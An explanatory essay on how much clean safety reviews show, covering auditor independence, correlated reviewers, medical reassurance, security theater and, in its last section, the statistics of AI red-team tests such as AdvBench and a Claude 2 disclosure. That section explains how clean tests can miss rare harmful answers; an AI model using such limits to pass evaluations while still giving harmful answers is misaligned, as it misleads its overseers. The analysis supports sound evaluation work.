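Requiring an audit doesn't make the auditor willing to report defects. Gujarat's audits were also compulsory and annual, and outside firms did them under a court's safeguards. If Illinois developers choose and pay their own auditors, those auditors will face the same temptation to please a client. A law can reduce that temptation by protecting auditors from dismissal over an unfavorable report and by having someone check their work.

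The value of a clean report also depends on the standard the auditors use. If they check a developer's conduct against its own published safety plan, a clean report shows that the developer followed the plan but gives less evidence that the plan was good.

### Auditing promises and auditing safety

Suppose a company promises to test every new model for its ability to help hackers before releasing it. An auditor can look at the records, interview the staff who ran the tests and confirm that the company kept its promise. A clean report is good evidence that the tests happened. How much it shows about whether the model is dangerous depends partly on how good the tests were.

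Two competent auditors who see the same records should usually agree on whether a test took place before a release, so a supervisor can check an audit of conduct much as the engineering colleges checked auditors' work in Gujarat. Safety audits are harder to check because two experts who study the same model may honestly disagree about how dangerous it is, and nobody has a measurement that would settle the matter. A conduct audit that finds no defect can therefore be strong evidence, usually stronger than a clean safety audit, but the claim it supports is modest and much less important.

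A company that keeps its promises may be more careful in general, so a clean conduct audit is some evidence of safety. It is weaker evidence if the company wrote its promises to be easy to keep.

### Whether Gujarat's reforms would work for AI

Brundage and colleagues recommend some measures that resemble the Gujarat reforms. They would require auditors to disclose financial ties and would standardise contracts so that companies couldn't shop around for a favourable verdict. People would have to wait for a period before moving between an AI company and an audit firm. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. A separate body would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

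Random assignment of auditors would be harder to copy in AI. Gujarat had dozens of certified firms that could measure pollution, and testing a textile plant's waste water reveals few trade secrets. An AI company could reasonably object to opening its files to an auditor it had not chosen, especially one who might work for a competitor the next month. There may also be few auditors with the right skills. An outside body could still choose the auditor from a short list of firms that the company had approved for security, and pay it from a fund to which all developers contribute.

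In Gujarat, a technician could back-check a reading by repeating it and comparing the two numbers. Back-checking an audit of an AI company is harder, because a second team of auditors might miss the same defects if it had the same blind spots or limited access as the first.

A supervisory body could instead test auditors by planting a defect for them to find. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which a supervisor secretly changes a condition at random and checks whether the inspector reports the change. With a developer's cooperation, the supervisory body could put a false entry in the release records or give auditors a model with a deliberate flaw. Auditors who didn't report the defect would have lacked access, skill or willingness, and interviews afterwards could help establish which. A report would show that the auditors could catch at least one defect. However, planted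 defects may be easier to find than natural ones, and auditors who expect a test may work harder than usual, so the share they catch is better treated as an upper limit on their normal detection rate than as an estimate of it.

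## Whether repeating a review adds safety

A faulty magnet unit for the Large Hadron Collider passed four engineering reviews. If each review had independently had a 50% chance of catching the error, all four would have missed it only about 6% of the time. The reviewers may have been unlucky, or engineers with similar training and methods may tend to overlook that kind of error. In the second case, a fifth review like the others would probably have missed it too.

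Repeating a review is very effective if the reviews are independent, meaning that one team's failure to see a defect doesn't make another team more likely to miss it. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 systems are defective, and each review catches 80% of the remaining defects. One review misses 20 defective systems, two independent reviews miss 4, and three miss about 1. The chance that a system that passes is defective falls from 2.2% after one review to 0.4% after two and 0.09% after three. Even when reviews are independent, each finds fewer defects than the one before (80, then 16, then 3) because fewer are left.

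### Easy and hard defects

Some defects are much harder to see than others, so reviewers tend to miss the same ones. Suppose a review has a 90% chance of finding an easy defect and a 10% chance of finding a hard one, and half of all defects are easy and half are hard. Of 100 defects, one review misses 5 easy ones and 45 hard ones, or 50%. A second review by similar people finds nearly all the remaining easy defects but only a tenth of the remaining hard ones, so the two reviews together miss 41%. If the two reviews' misses were independent, they would together miss 25%.

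The table applies these figures to 1,000 systems, 100 of them defective.

| Clean reviews | Defects missed if reviews are independent | Defects missed if half are easy and half hard | Chance of a defect after passing (independent) | Chance of a defect after passing (easy and hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 25% | 41% | 2.7% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 36.5% | 1.4% | 3.9% |
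| 10 | 0.1% | 17% | 0.01% | 1.9% |

Five independent reviews would be enough to miss fewer than 5% of defects. With easy and hard defects, it would take 22.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out the mathematics for systems that run several separately written programs and accept the majority's answer. They proved that such programs fail independently only if every input is equally likely to defeat a programmer. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, proved the equivalent result for people looking for faults. If m is the chance that a review misses a particular defect, then for two reviews of the same kind:

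chance that both miss a defect = (average of m)² + variance of m

Suppose a review has a 0.1 chance of missing an easy defect and a 0.9 chance of missing a hard one, and the two kinds are equally common. The average chance of a miss is 0.5, so if two reviews were independent, both would miss a defect with probability 0.25. The actual probability is 0.41, because the variance in the chance of a miss adds 0.16. This variance is zero only if all defects are equally hard to find, so in any other case assuming independence makes repeated reviews look better than they are.

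Assuming that programs fail independently can greatly overstate how much reliability is gained by adding more of them. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, each program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. Five programs that vote would be more than 100,000 times as reliable as one if they failed independently, but they are only about 100 times as reliable when some inputs are harder than others.

Voting is a particularly poor way to combine reviews. If three reviewers report only the defects that at least two of them see, they report 97% of the easy defects and 3% of the hard ones. They still miss half of all defects, as many as a single reviewer would. A panel does better if it reports everything any member flags, although this produces more false alarms.

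### Evidence that people make the same mistakes

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, asked 27 students at two American universities to each write the same program without discussing it. The program used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Every version passed 200 acceptance tests, and the researchers then ran each one on a million more. Six versions never failed, and the worst succeeded 99% of the time. But on 1,255 of the tests, two or more versions failed together. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to about 126 such tests.

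About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. For example, four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer rounds its results.

These students were writing programs, not reviewing them, but a reviewer who shared the mistaken belief about cosines would presumably have approved the code. Knight and Leveson also suggest that compilers and tests may catch one person's slips more easily than misconceptions many people share. If so, defects that survive one review are more likely than others to survive the next.

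The experiment covered only one small program, and most of the students had little professional experience. Advocates of running several versions criticised it, prompting Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. But *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports a similar result for 48 versions written by AI systems. Two or more failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected. Extra versions still reduced failures, since a single program failed 387 times on average and a group of three that voted failed 131 times.

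### Reviewers with different blind spots

A second review adds more if its reviewers are good at finding what the first ones miss. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs that teams develop by different methods. They showed that these programs fail together less often, and that in theory they can fail together even less often than programs whose failures are independent.

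The same is true of reviews. The table shows what happens when different reviewers follow the first review in the example.

| Second reviewer | Easy defects found | Hard defects found | Defects both reviewers miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same strengths as the first | 90% | 10% | 41% |
| Equally good at both kinds | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Opposite strengths | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Weaker, but equally good at both kinds | 30% | 30% | 35% |

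The weaker reviewer finds only 30% of defects alone, compared with 50% for the first reviewer, but is still a better second reviewer than someone with the first one's strengths. In this example, the same is true of anyone who finds more than 18% of each kind of defect.

Littlewood and colleagues illustrated this with an experiment on railway signalling programs. The experimenters trained some computer science students to find faults by reading code and others by running tests, then planted eight faults in each of two programs. In one program, 94% of the testers missed a fault that only 15% of the code readers missed, but the code readers had more trouble than the testers with some other faults.

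Littlewood and colleagues used students' individual results to calculate how many faults pairs of students would miss. In one program, two code checkers would miss 25% of the faults and two testers 33%, but one of each would miss only 18%. In the other program, the figures were 24%, 28% and 20%. The researchers assumed that the two people in a pair work separately. A tester who has read the checker's report may look in the same places.

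Changing reviewers may not help much if the new ones think like the old ones. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how programmers work would do little to reduce shared faults. AI reviewers can have the same problem even if they come from different companies. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) argues that people who use several AI models to check a decision should measure how often the models agree on a wrong answer. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) found that pairing AI-written programs can improve reliability, especially if the programs come from different sources, but that their failures remain correlated.

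### When more clean tests stop raising confidence

Different tests can also miss the same defects. A self-driving car that passes 10,000 tests on the same dry road has shown little more than it did in the first hundred. Salako and Zhao found that when assessors can't rule out that their tests share this weakness, their confidence can rise at first and then fall as they see more passed tests.

A simplified example shows why. Before testing, an assessor considers three possibilities:

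- The system is good, failing once in 100,000 uses, and the tests are independent (90%).
- The system is poor, failing once in 1,000 uses, and the tests are independent (5%).
- The system is equally poor, but the tests are so alike that it will pass all of them or fail all of them (5%).

| Tests without a failure | Confidence that the system is good |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 93% |
| 10,000 | 94% |
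| 100,000 | 87% |
| 1,000,000 | Less than 0.1% |

If the tests are independent, passing the early ones is evidence that the system isn't a poor one, because a poor system would probably have failed by then. But even a good system that fails once in 100,000 tests should fail about ten times in a million independent tests. A perfect record over that many tests is much easier to explain if the tests are all alike. They may all be too easy, or the program that marks the answers may be wrong.

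If the good system had no defects, it would never fail, so confidence would rise to about 95% and stay there. In preliminary results, Salako and Zhao also found a much smaller problem when the assessor has reason to think the software may be free of faults. In either case, an assessor learns more by changing the tests than by running more of the same ones.

A few failures can be more reassuring than none, according to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. Isolated failures are evidence that the tests can expose a problem and that failures don't come in long runs.

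### Estimating what both reviewers missed

When two reviewers do find defects, the overlap between their lists can help estimate how many remain. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose one reviewer finds 20 defects and another finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's defects, so we can guess that this reviewer finds about half of all defects. That suggests a total of 30. The two reviewers found 25 different defects between them, leaving an estimated 5. In general:

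estimated total = (number A found × number B found) ÷ number both found

If neither reviewer finds anything, the formula gives zero divided by zero. There may be no defects, or both reviewers may be unable to see the ones that exist, and the method can't distinguish these cases without overlap between their findings. Evidence about the detection rate has to come from another source, such as past reviews or planted defects.

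The method can also mislead when the reviewers' lists overlap heavily, because it assumes that the reviewers are independent. With 50 easy and 50 hard defects, two similar reviewers would each find 50 on average, with 41 on both lists. The formula then gives a total of 61 defects. The reviewers found 59 between them, so the estimate is that 2 remain, when the actual number is 41.

### When people know that someone else will check

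A second check can make people less careful with the first. Two people might each catch 80% of defects when working alone, but only 55% when they relax because someone else is also checking. Even if their checks are independent, together they would miss about 20% of defects, the same share as one careful person working alone.

Many hospitals require two nurses to check high-risk medicines before giving them to a patient. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, write that each nurse may rely on the other to notice mistakes, and that a junior nurse may hesitate to question a senior one. The second nurse often confirms the first one's answer instead of working it out separately. In studies that observed nurses at work, the share of doses that got the required double-check ranged from about half to nearly all.

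*Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that nurses could have caught when they double-checked the medicine, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong and didn't notice the error. In another simulation, *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff typically completed only one of the seven items in a double-check.

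Evidence from real wards is more favourable, though weak. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison in which staff made 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines with single-checking and 2.12 with double-checking, a 29% reduction, or about one fewer error per 1,200 medicines. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* links double-checking to a 30% lower risk of missed doses. But Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier review that found only three good-quality studies. One found significantly fewer errors with double-checking, another found no association, and the third measured only whether nurses did the checks.

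These studies don't isolate the effect of knowing that a colleague will check, because nurses also skip or rush checks when they are busy, interrupted, or without a second nurse available. They do show that two signatures are poor evidence of two independent checks. A hospital could get more from the second check by having the second nurse calculate the dose without seeing the first nurse's answer. Zhao and colleagues also recommend saving double-checks for higher-risk situations and providing enough staff to do them.

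### When an old clean result expires

The case for repeating a review is much stronger when the system has changed since the last one. Suppose a system had a 10% chance of containing a defect, and passing a review that catches 80% of defects lowered that chance to 2.2%. If the owner's changes have a 1% chance of introducing a defect each month, the chance that the system has one rises above 10% in the ninth month and reaches 13% after a year. A second clean review would then lower it to about 3%. A second review the day after the first could have lowered the chance by less than two percentage points, even if the two reviews were independent.

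The old result still has some value after a year, since without it the chance of a defect would be 20%. But by then the 2.2% figure is much too low.

A clean result can also become outdated when the system stays the same but people start using it differently. For example, testing a battery when it is cool gives little evidence about whether it is safe when hot. New threats can make a result outdated too. If burglars discover a way to open a door lock that passed inspection, the lock has the same weakness as before, but more people can exploit it, and an inspector who knows the method can now look for it.

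Owners can tie reviews to changes instead of fixed dates. A major software update or a new type of customer could trigger a review of whatever it affects. Regular checks are still needed to catch changes that nobody announces, such as a worn part or a severed cable.

### When repetition pays

Repeating the same review soon after a clean result makes sense if defects tend to get through by chance. A tired inspector may miss a crack they would see the next morning, and someone who examined 50 of a bridge's 1,000 welds can learn more by examining another 50. If a crack is too small for the inspector's equipment to show, another look with the same equipment won't help.

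The choice of second reviewer can matter a lot. Suppose, as before, that a defective system causes $100 million of harm on average and a repair costs $20 million. A system had a 10% chance of a defect before it passed the review that finds 90% of easy defects and 10% of hard ones. The owner plans to release it but would repair any defect that a second review found. A second review of the same kind is worth about $0.8 million. One that finds 10% of easy defects and 90% of hard ones is worth about $3.5 million, because it is more than four times as likely to find a remaining defect.

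Quick checks can be worth repeating even if they rarely find anything. CERN's daily check of its detectors takes about seven minutes, and a cable can break on any day. Repeating the three-month audit that often would make little sense, but repeating it after a major redesign could be worthwhile.

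## Whether clean results relieve worry, and whether relief is worth paying for

Doctors often order a scan or blood test they expect to be normal because they think the result will calm the patient. Someone who says that a clean safety review "only reduces worry" assumes that it does reduce worry and that relief is worth little. Medical researchers have tested the first assumption in randomised trials. Economists and lawyers have argued about the second, partly using the example of an imaginary town with harmless drinking water.

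### Tests for patients who are probably well

Rolfe and Burton (2013), in *Reassurance After Diagnostic Testing With a Low Pretest Probability of Serious Disease*, reviewed 14 randomised trials with 3,828 patients. The patients had indigestion, back pain, chest pain, headaches or palpitations, but their doctors had little reason to suspect a serious disease. Each trial compared patients who were tested early with patients who at first were not. An odds ratio below 1 means the outcome was less common among the tested patients.

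| Outcome after testing | Trials | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Worry about serious illness, long term | 3 | 0.87 (0.55 to 1.39) |
| Symptoms persisting, long term | 10 | 0.99 (0.85 to 1.15) |
| Later visits to the doctor | 9 | 0.77 (0.62 to 0.96) |

Two trials also measured general anxiety. At the longer follow-up it was slightly higher among the tested patients, though the difference could be due to chance.

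The result for worry comes from only about 330 patients. If 30% of untested patients were still worried, the best estimate for tested patients would be 27%, but anything from 19% to 37% would fit the data. The trials therefore don't rule out a useful reduction in worry, but they make it unlikely that a test gives lasting relief to most of the patients who would otherwise stay worried.

These trials also measure the effect of having a test, which isn't quite the same as the effect of a clean result. The palpitations trial accounts for most of the apparent rise in anxiety, and doctors in that trial diagnosed a relevant heart problem in 22% of patients in each group. Bad news for some patients could have masked relief among the rest.

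Rolfe and Burton suspect that the relief is real but brief. Observational studies suggest that worry can return within hours of a normal result, while the trials measured it weeks or months later. A patient may briefly feel relieved without changing their mind about what the symptoms mean. One likely reason is that the symptoms continue. For example, a person's back may still hurt after a normal X-ray has made some causes of the pain less probable.

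Worry that comes back so soon doesn't reflect the evidence. A patient who believed there was a 30% chance of serious disease should lower that to about 4% after a clean result from a test that catches 90% of cases. The patient has learned a lot from the result, even if it barely changes the estimate of a doctor who put the chance at 1% all along.

Some patients gain more than the averages suggest. In the headache trial, a brain scan reduced worry more among patients who were already very anxious. In one of the back-pain trials, patients said they would pay for the reassurance of a normal X-ray, although the X-ray had no detectable effect on their concern. They may have valued a few hours of relief that the later questionnaires missed.

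The fall in later visits is small and depends on leaving out two trials with outlying results. One was tiny, and the other, from the 1980s, had the largest fall but predates the modern cure for stomach ulcers. Without them, doctors would have to test 16 to 26 patients to avoid one visit. Kurt Kroenke, who wrote a commentary on the review, calculated that this much testing would cost $4,000 to $16,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In many patients, diagnostic testing isn’t reassuring after all* (2013).

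Explaining things to patients may work about as well. The Incidental Economist, a health-policy blog, quotes a study of back pain by Adrian Traeger and colleagues in which doctors needed to give structured education to 17 patients to prevent one visit. Some patients also trust a doctor's physical examination more than a laboratory test. In the interviews for *‘The doctors were more knowledgeable about what I had’*, a minority of people with respiratory infections said that a careful examination had already reassured them before any test.

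Relief sometimes lasts for months. *An intervention to reassure patients about test results*, a pilot trial at a chest pain clinic, compared a discussion of the results with a pamphlet. About half the patients in each group counted as reassured, both straight after the clinic and six months later. Everyone in the trial had been tested, so the trial can't show how many would have felt reassured without a test.

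### Health checks for people who feel well

People who live near a chemical plant usually have no symptom to remind them of the danger. In that respect they are more like healthy people who go for a general check-up than like patients with back pain.

Check-ups do little to keep people alive. Cochrane's *General health checks for reducing illness and mortality* covers 17 randomised trials, of which 15 reported results for 251,891 people. Eleven of them recorded deaths, 21,535 in all, and people invited to a health check were as likely to die as people who weren't (risk ratio 1.00, confidence interval 0.97 to 1.03). Cochrane suggests that family doctors already spot many people at high risk, and that those at highest risk may not turn up. However, according to the commentary *General Health Checks in Adults for Reducing Disease-Related Morbidity and Mortality*, the trials predate most modern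 preventive care.

Cochrane lists reassurance among the purposes of a health check, but the trials mostly measured disease and death. In *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of general health checks in adults*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also examined psychological effects. They found ten studies, seven of them randomised, with mostly neutral or slightly positive effects. In Inter99, a large Danish trial, health checks temporarily eased anxiety and depression, with some of the improvement lasting up to ten months. Another Danish trial found no psychological effect after 25 years.

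Wang and colleagues rate this evidence as low in certainty. One very large study from Taiwan linked screening to a higher risk of suicide among people over 65, but it wasn't randomised, so the people who went for screening may have differed from those who didn't. As with the tests for symptoms, these averages combine people who passed with people who received bad news. A clean result probably brings modest relief that lasts for months in some people and hours in others. Anyone who defends a safety review because it calms people should say how long the calm will last.

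### Happyville

Relief can be valuable even if the danger was never real. Portney (1992), in *Trouble in Happyville*, asks readers to imagine that they direct environmental protection in a town of 1,000 adults. A natural substance has got into the drinking water, and every resident believes it may explain the town's above-average cancer rate. The world's ten best risk assessors, including several who work for a campaign against environmental cancer, find no sign that it causes cancer, even at much higher doses. The director has explained this skilfully and often, but the residents distrust all officials and are still frightened. Each would pay $1,000 a year for a system to remove the substance.

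Portney asked what the yearly benefits of removing it would be: $1 million, nothing, or something in between.

The case for $1 million starts from economists' usual practice of measuring benefits by what people are willing to pay, without asking whether they have good reasons. The residents would be spending their own money on something they all want, and it's hard to see what entitles the director to stop them. Their fear also does real harm, since a parent who lies awake worrying about the water loses just as much sleep if the water is safe.

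In *Fear Assessment* (2004), the law professor Matthew Adler proposes that analysts include fear directly in cost-benefit calculations, treating it like a headache or a cough. They would predict how many "fear-days" a regulation would prevent and multiply that number by a standard price, set by interviewing people about what they would pay to avoid one fear-day.

This method can give less than $1 million, because each resident's $1,000 buys protection from cancer as well as relief from fear, and the protection is worth nothing if the experts are right. Suppose each resident has 50 fear-days a year and would pay $8 to avoid each one. Relief is then worth $400 a person, or $400,000 for the town. This seems a better answer than $1 million or zero, provided the treatment system would end the fear. The fear could continue if residents who don't believe officials about the water don't believe them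 about the treatment system either.

The case against paying for relief is that it rewards a mistake. The economist Robert Pollak discussed such cases in *Imagined Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (1998). Someone who pays for a quieter street gets the quiet they wanted, but Happyville's residents want the treatment system in order to avoid cancer, and it won't help with that. If they accepted the evidence, they would regret having paid.

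Sunstein (2001), a law professor, argues in *The Laws of Fear* that regulators should "respond to people's values, not to their errors". He describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency compared the public's ranking of health risks with that of its own experts in the late 1980s. Radioactive waste and hazardous waste sites were among the public's greatest concerns, but the experts put neither in their top category. The experts ranked radon gas inside homes high, while the public ranked it near the bottom. The agency noticed that its spending seemed to follow the public's ranking. Sunstein says better priorities could save tens of thousands of lives, tens of billions of dollars, or both.

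This objection is strongest when the money for relief and protection has to come from the same budget. If an agency spends a million dollars treating harmless water, it can't spend that money on radon. In Happyville, the residents would otherwise spend the money on themselves, so buying a filter need not lead to any deaths.

Portney's second question is about a case in which a factory had polluted the water and the residents sued it. Would someone who put the benefits of cleaning at $1 million also make the factory pay $1 million a year in damages, for a substance that no expert thinks is harmful? That is much harder to accept than letting people buy their own relief, because somebody else would have to pay. The amount would also depend on how frightened the neighbours were, so a rumour could raise it.

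Informing people would be the cheapest answer, but Portney rules it out by assuming that the residents can't be convinced. Real communities are rarely so stubborn, though reassuring them can backfire. Sunstein, drawing on the psychologist Paul Slovic, reports that when people aren't worried about a risk, further assurances tend to make them anxious.

*Regulation in Happyville* (Salanié and Treich, 2009) compares two kinds of director deciding whether to clean water that residents fear. A "populist" director judges welfare by the citizens' beliefs and invests in the clean-up. A "paternalistic" director relies on his or her own beliefs and gives the residents' fear no weight, but may still invest because citizens change their behaviour in response to regulation.

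Suppose a town's tap water is safe, but its 1,000 residents distrust it and each spend $300 a year on bottled water. If treating the tap water costs $200 per resident a year and persuades them all to drink it, the town saves $100,000 a year. A clean safety review can save money in the same way if it persuades people to stop paying for protection they don't need.

### A review that pays for itself in relief

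Suppose 10,000 people live below a dam. Engineers have excellent evidence that it is sound, so another review has almost no chance of finding a defect. But 2,000 of the residents each worry about it on 50 days a year, for a total of 100,000 fear-days. An independent review would cost $150,000. If a clean result removed a fifth of the fear-days for one year, and avoiding each one was worth $10, the relief would be worth $200,000, so the review would pass a cost-benefit test without changing the risk.

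This result depends heavily on its assumptions. If the relief lasted one month, it would be worth only about $17,000. The review could also frighten some of the 8,000 people who had never thought about the dam. If one in ten of them began to worry on 25 days a year, that would add 20,000 fear-days and cancel out the relief.

Explaining the existing evidence might be a better use of the money. Public meetings that cost $20,000 and removed only a tenth of the fear-days would produce a net gain of $80,000, compared with $50,000 for the review.

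Relief can also lead to deaths. Even a sound dam can overflow in an extreme flood. Suppose the chance of this is 1 in 10,000 a year, and that such a flood would kill 20 residents if they kept up their evacuation drills but 120 if they stopped attending after hearing that the dam had passed its review. The extra 100 deaths, multiplied by the chance of a flood, come to 0.01 expected deaths a year. At $10 million per life, a figure in the range that American regulators use, the expected loss is $100,000 a year.

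| Case | Value of relief | Cost | Expected extra harm | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review, relief lasts a year | $200,000 | $150,000 | None | +$50,000 |
| Review, relief lasts a month | $17,000 | $150,000 | None | −$133,000 |
| Public meetings | $100,000 | $20,000 | None | +$80,000 |
| Review, relief lasts a year, drills stop | $200,000 | $150,000 | $100,000 | −$50,000 |

The studies of inspections and audits found no general slide into carelessness after a clean result, so the last row describes a risk to guard against rather than an expected outcome. *The contribution of a negative colorectal screening test result to symptom appraisal* gives a medical example of how it could happen, from interviews with people who developed bowel cancer after a screening test had found nothing. Some had taken the result as "an all clear", and some remembered only in hindsight that the screening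 programme's leaflets had told them to watch for symptoms anyway. Because everyone interviewed had cancer, the study can't show how often a negative result leads people to ignore symptoms. The residents below the dam would at least need to hear, along with the good news, that the review looked for defects and that the drills are for floods.

### Security theater

Bruce Schneier, an American security expert, popularised the term "security theater" in *Beyond Fear* (2003) for measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. One example he gives is the soldiers who guarded American airports with unloaded guns after the September 2001 attacks. Schneier has often criticised the expense of such measures since then.

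In a 2007 essay, *In Praise of Security Theater*, Schneier partly defended security measures that mainly reassure people. He had visited friends with a new baby at a hospital where each newborn wore an electronic bracelet that set off an alarm if anyone carried the baby out of the ward. He put a baby's chance of abduction at about 1 in 375,000, far below the other risks of infancy. He thought the bracelets were mainly for the parents, who could relax when a nurse took the baby away for tests. He defended them because they were cheap and parents' fear was out of proportion to the danger.

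Schneier defends tamper-resistant packaging for medicines in the same way. American manufacturers adopted it after somebody poisoned Tylenol, a painkiller, in 1982. A determined poisoner could get round the packaging, but the risk was tiny and people were terrified.

Schneier treats security as both a fact and a feeling. In his view, security theater is useful when it lowers excessive fear to the level of the real danger, and harmful when it leaves people feeling safer than they are. Happyville and the dam are examples of useful theater. The Nimrod safety case is not, because the crews were in more danger than the officials who approved it believed.

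This defence is hard to apply to safety reviews because somebody has to know the real danger beforehand. A hospital can measure the danger by counting abductions, but an official who orders an empty review because the danger is "obviously" small is relying on the judgement that a proper review would check. An empty review will calm people just as well if the official is wrong.

### Whether officials may order a review to calm people

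An official can order a thorough review to calm the public without deceiving anybody. The official's motive doesn't change the review's chance of finding a defect. If the reviewers can look wherever they like and the official will publish whatever they find, a clean result is as strong evidence as it would have been if the official had shared the public's worry.

A review that can't find anything relieves worry only if people misunderstand it. Suppose the Happyville director could spend $20,000 a year on an empty building with a humming pump inside, and it would relieve residents as much as a real treatment plant. If relief were all that mattered, the empty building would be the better buy. Most people would still object, because the residents agreed to pay for clean water and the director would be taking their money for something else. Someone who values relief can accept this objection,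 since it requires only that people know what they are paying for.

Officials also have a practical reason to be honest. Slovic asked people how 45 imaginary news events would affect their trust in a nuclear power plant. As Sunstein recounts, bad news had a much stronger effect than good news, and a year without any safety problems did little to raise trust. If a clean year raises trust so little, officials can't expect to quickly regain the trust they would lose if a sham review were exposed, and the next clean result might not reassure anyone, even if it came from a real review.

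Sunstein mostly wants regulators to follow the science, but he accepts that regulation needs public confidence to work, even where a lack of confidence isn't fully rational. Building that confidence is a respectable reason to order a review, and officials can be open about it. An official could say that engineers think the dam is sound, but many residents are worried, so outsiders will check it. People who hear this may find a clean result a little less impressive than if they thought the official had doubts, but they will be responding to the evidence they actually have.

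An official who orders a safety review to calm people should always disclose that purpose if it has affected the work. An official in a hurry might ask for a two-week review instead of a three-month one, or leave out the part of the dam that is hardest to inspect. Residents who hear only that the dam "passed" would then be more reassured than the result justifies. They need to know what the reviewers examined, how likely they were to find a defect there, and why the official set a short deadline.

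## What a clean safety test of an AI model shows

When a dam or a factory passes a safety review, people usually have to guess how likely the reviewers were to find a defect. Anyone can calculate this likelihood for one common test of AI models. Before release, a company sends the model hundreds of prompts that invite a harmful answer, such as requests for help with a crime, and counts the harmful answers. If there are none, the company may cite the result as part of its case for release.

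In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026), who works at the research arm of the security company APIsec, calculates how far a clean test result should change anyone's mind. Kaur rejects the view that these tests are nearly worthless. They can be strong evidence about common harms, but they reveal very little about rare ones.

### No harmful answers to 520 prompts

If a model gives harmful answers to a share p of prompts, and each answer is independent of the others, the chance of no harmful answers to n prompts is (1 − p)^n. Kaur compares a model with an unacceptable harm rate, h, to one with an acceptable rate, a. The likelihood ratio for a clean test is:

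likelihood ratio = [(1 − h) ÷ (1 − a)]^n

AdvBench, a widely used test set, has 520 prompts. The table assumes that the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable rate, because Kaur says a halving is the improvement most often claimed in safety reports. It also assumes a 10% chance, before the test, that the model has the unacceptable rate.

| Harm rates compared | Chance of a clean test at the higher rate | Chance of a clean test at the lower rate | Likelihood ratio | Chance of the higher rate after a clean test |
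|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.5% | 7.4% | 0.073 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 59% | 77% | 0.77 | 7.9% |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 95% | 97% | 0.97 | 9.8% |

The clean result in the first row is good evidence that the model does not have the unacceptable rate. Kaur puts it at 3.8 bits, and each bit halves the odds that the model has that rate. In the second row, a model with the unacceptable rate would pass more often than not, so a pass hardly changes those odds.

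The second row looks weak partly because even the acceptable model gives some harmful answers. If it never gave any, the likelihood ratio would be 0.59, and a perfect score would still lower the 10% only to 6.2%.

A clean test also supports an upper limit on the rate of harmful answers. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the rule of three puts that rate below about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. That limit may be far too high for a popular product. A model that gives dangerous answers to ten in every million such requests would pass the test 99.5% of the time.

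Kaur also points out that, at the rates in the first row, a clean test provides more evidence than a test with one harmful answer (3.8 bits against 2.8). Both results favor the lower rate, because a model with a 1% harm rate would give about five harmful answers to 520 prompts. When the unacceptable rate is below about 0.13%, one harmful answer is stronger evidence than a clean test, and it counts against the model.

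### When the harm is rare

Testers can use the same formula to find how many prompts they need. If R is the likelihood ratio they want from a clean test, then approximately:

n = −ln(R) ÷ (h − a)

A clean test needs 138 prompts to halve the odds that a model's failure rate is unacceptable, if the unacceptable rate is 1%. It needs 13,862 if that rate is 0.01% and 138,629 if it is 0.001%. Kaur assumes that nobody can afford more than 100,000 independent prompts. On that assumption, a clean test can't halve the odds if the unacceptable rate is below about 1 in 72,000.

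Many decisions require stronger evidence. Suppose a regulator starts with even odds that a model is unsafe and thinks releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. To justify release, the regulator needs a likelihood ratio of 0.01, which requires 915 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1% and about 92,000 at 0.01%.

Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger, such as help with making a biological weapon, is below the 1-in-72,000 boundary, because nobody has good figures for how often models give such help. But if a company suspects that a danger is that rare, Kaur thinks it should say that clean tests can't rule it out and name the other evidence it relies on. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, propose a similar rule for content moderation checks. They would report a check that could never have found a fault as "uninformative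 rather than clean".

### Prompts that are too much alike

These figures assume independent answers, but people often write test prompts by varying a few templates, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Kaur uses a standard statistical correction for this. If prompts come in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. In the first row of the table, a clean result would then lower the 10% to about 5% instead of 0.8%.

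Whether a safety test counts prompts or responses affects what its result shows. In an old disclosure, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported testing Claude 2 on 328 prompts and finding a harmful response to four of them. It had collected five responses to each prompt, and for one of the four, about half the responses were harmful. The 1,640 responses were therefore not independent trials. Readers also cannot work out how often a single response was harmful, the rate that matters to users.

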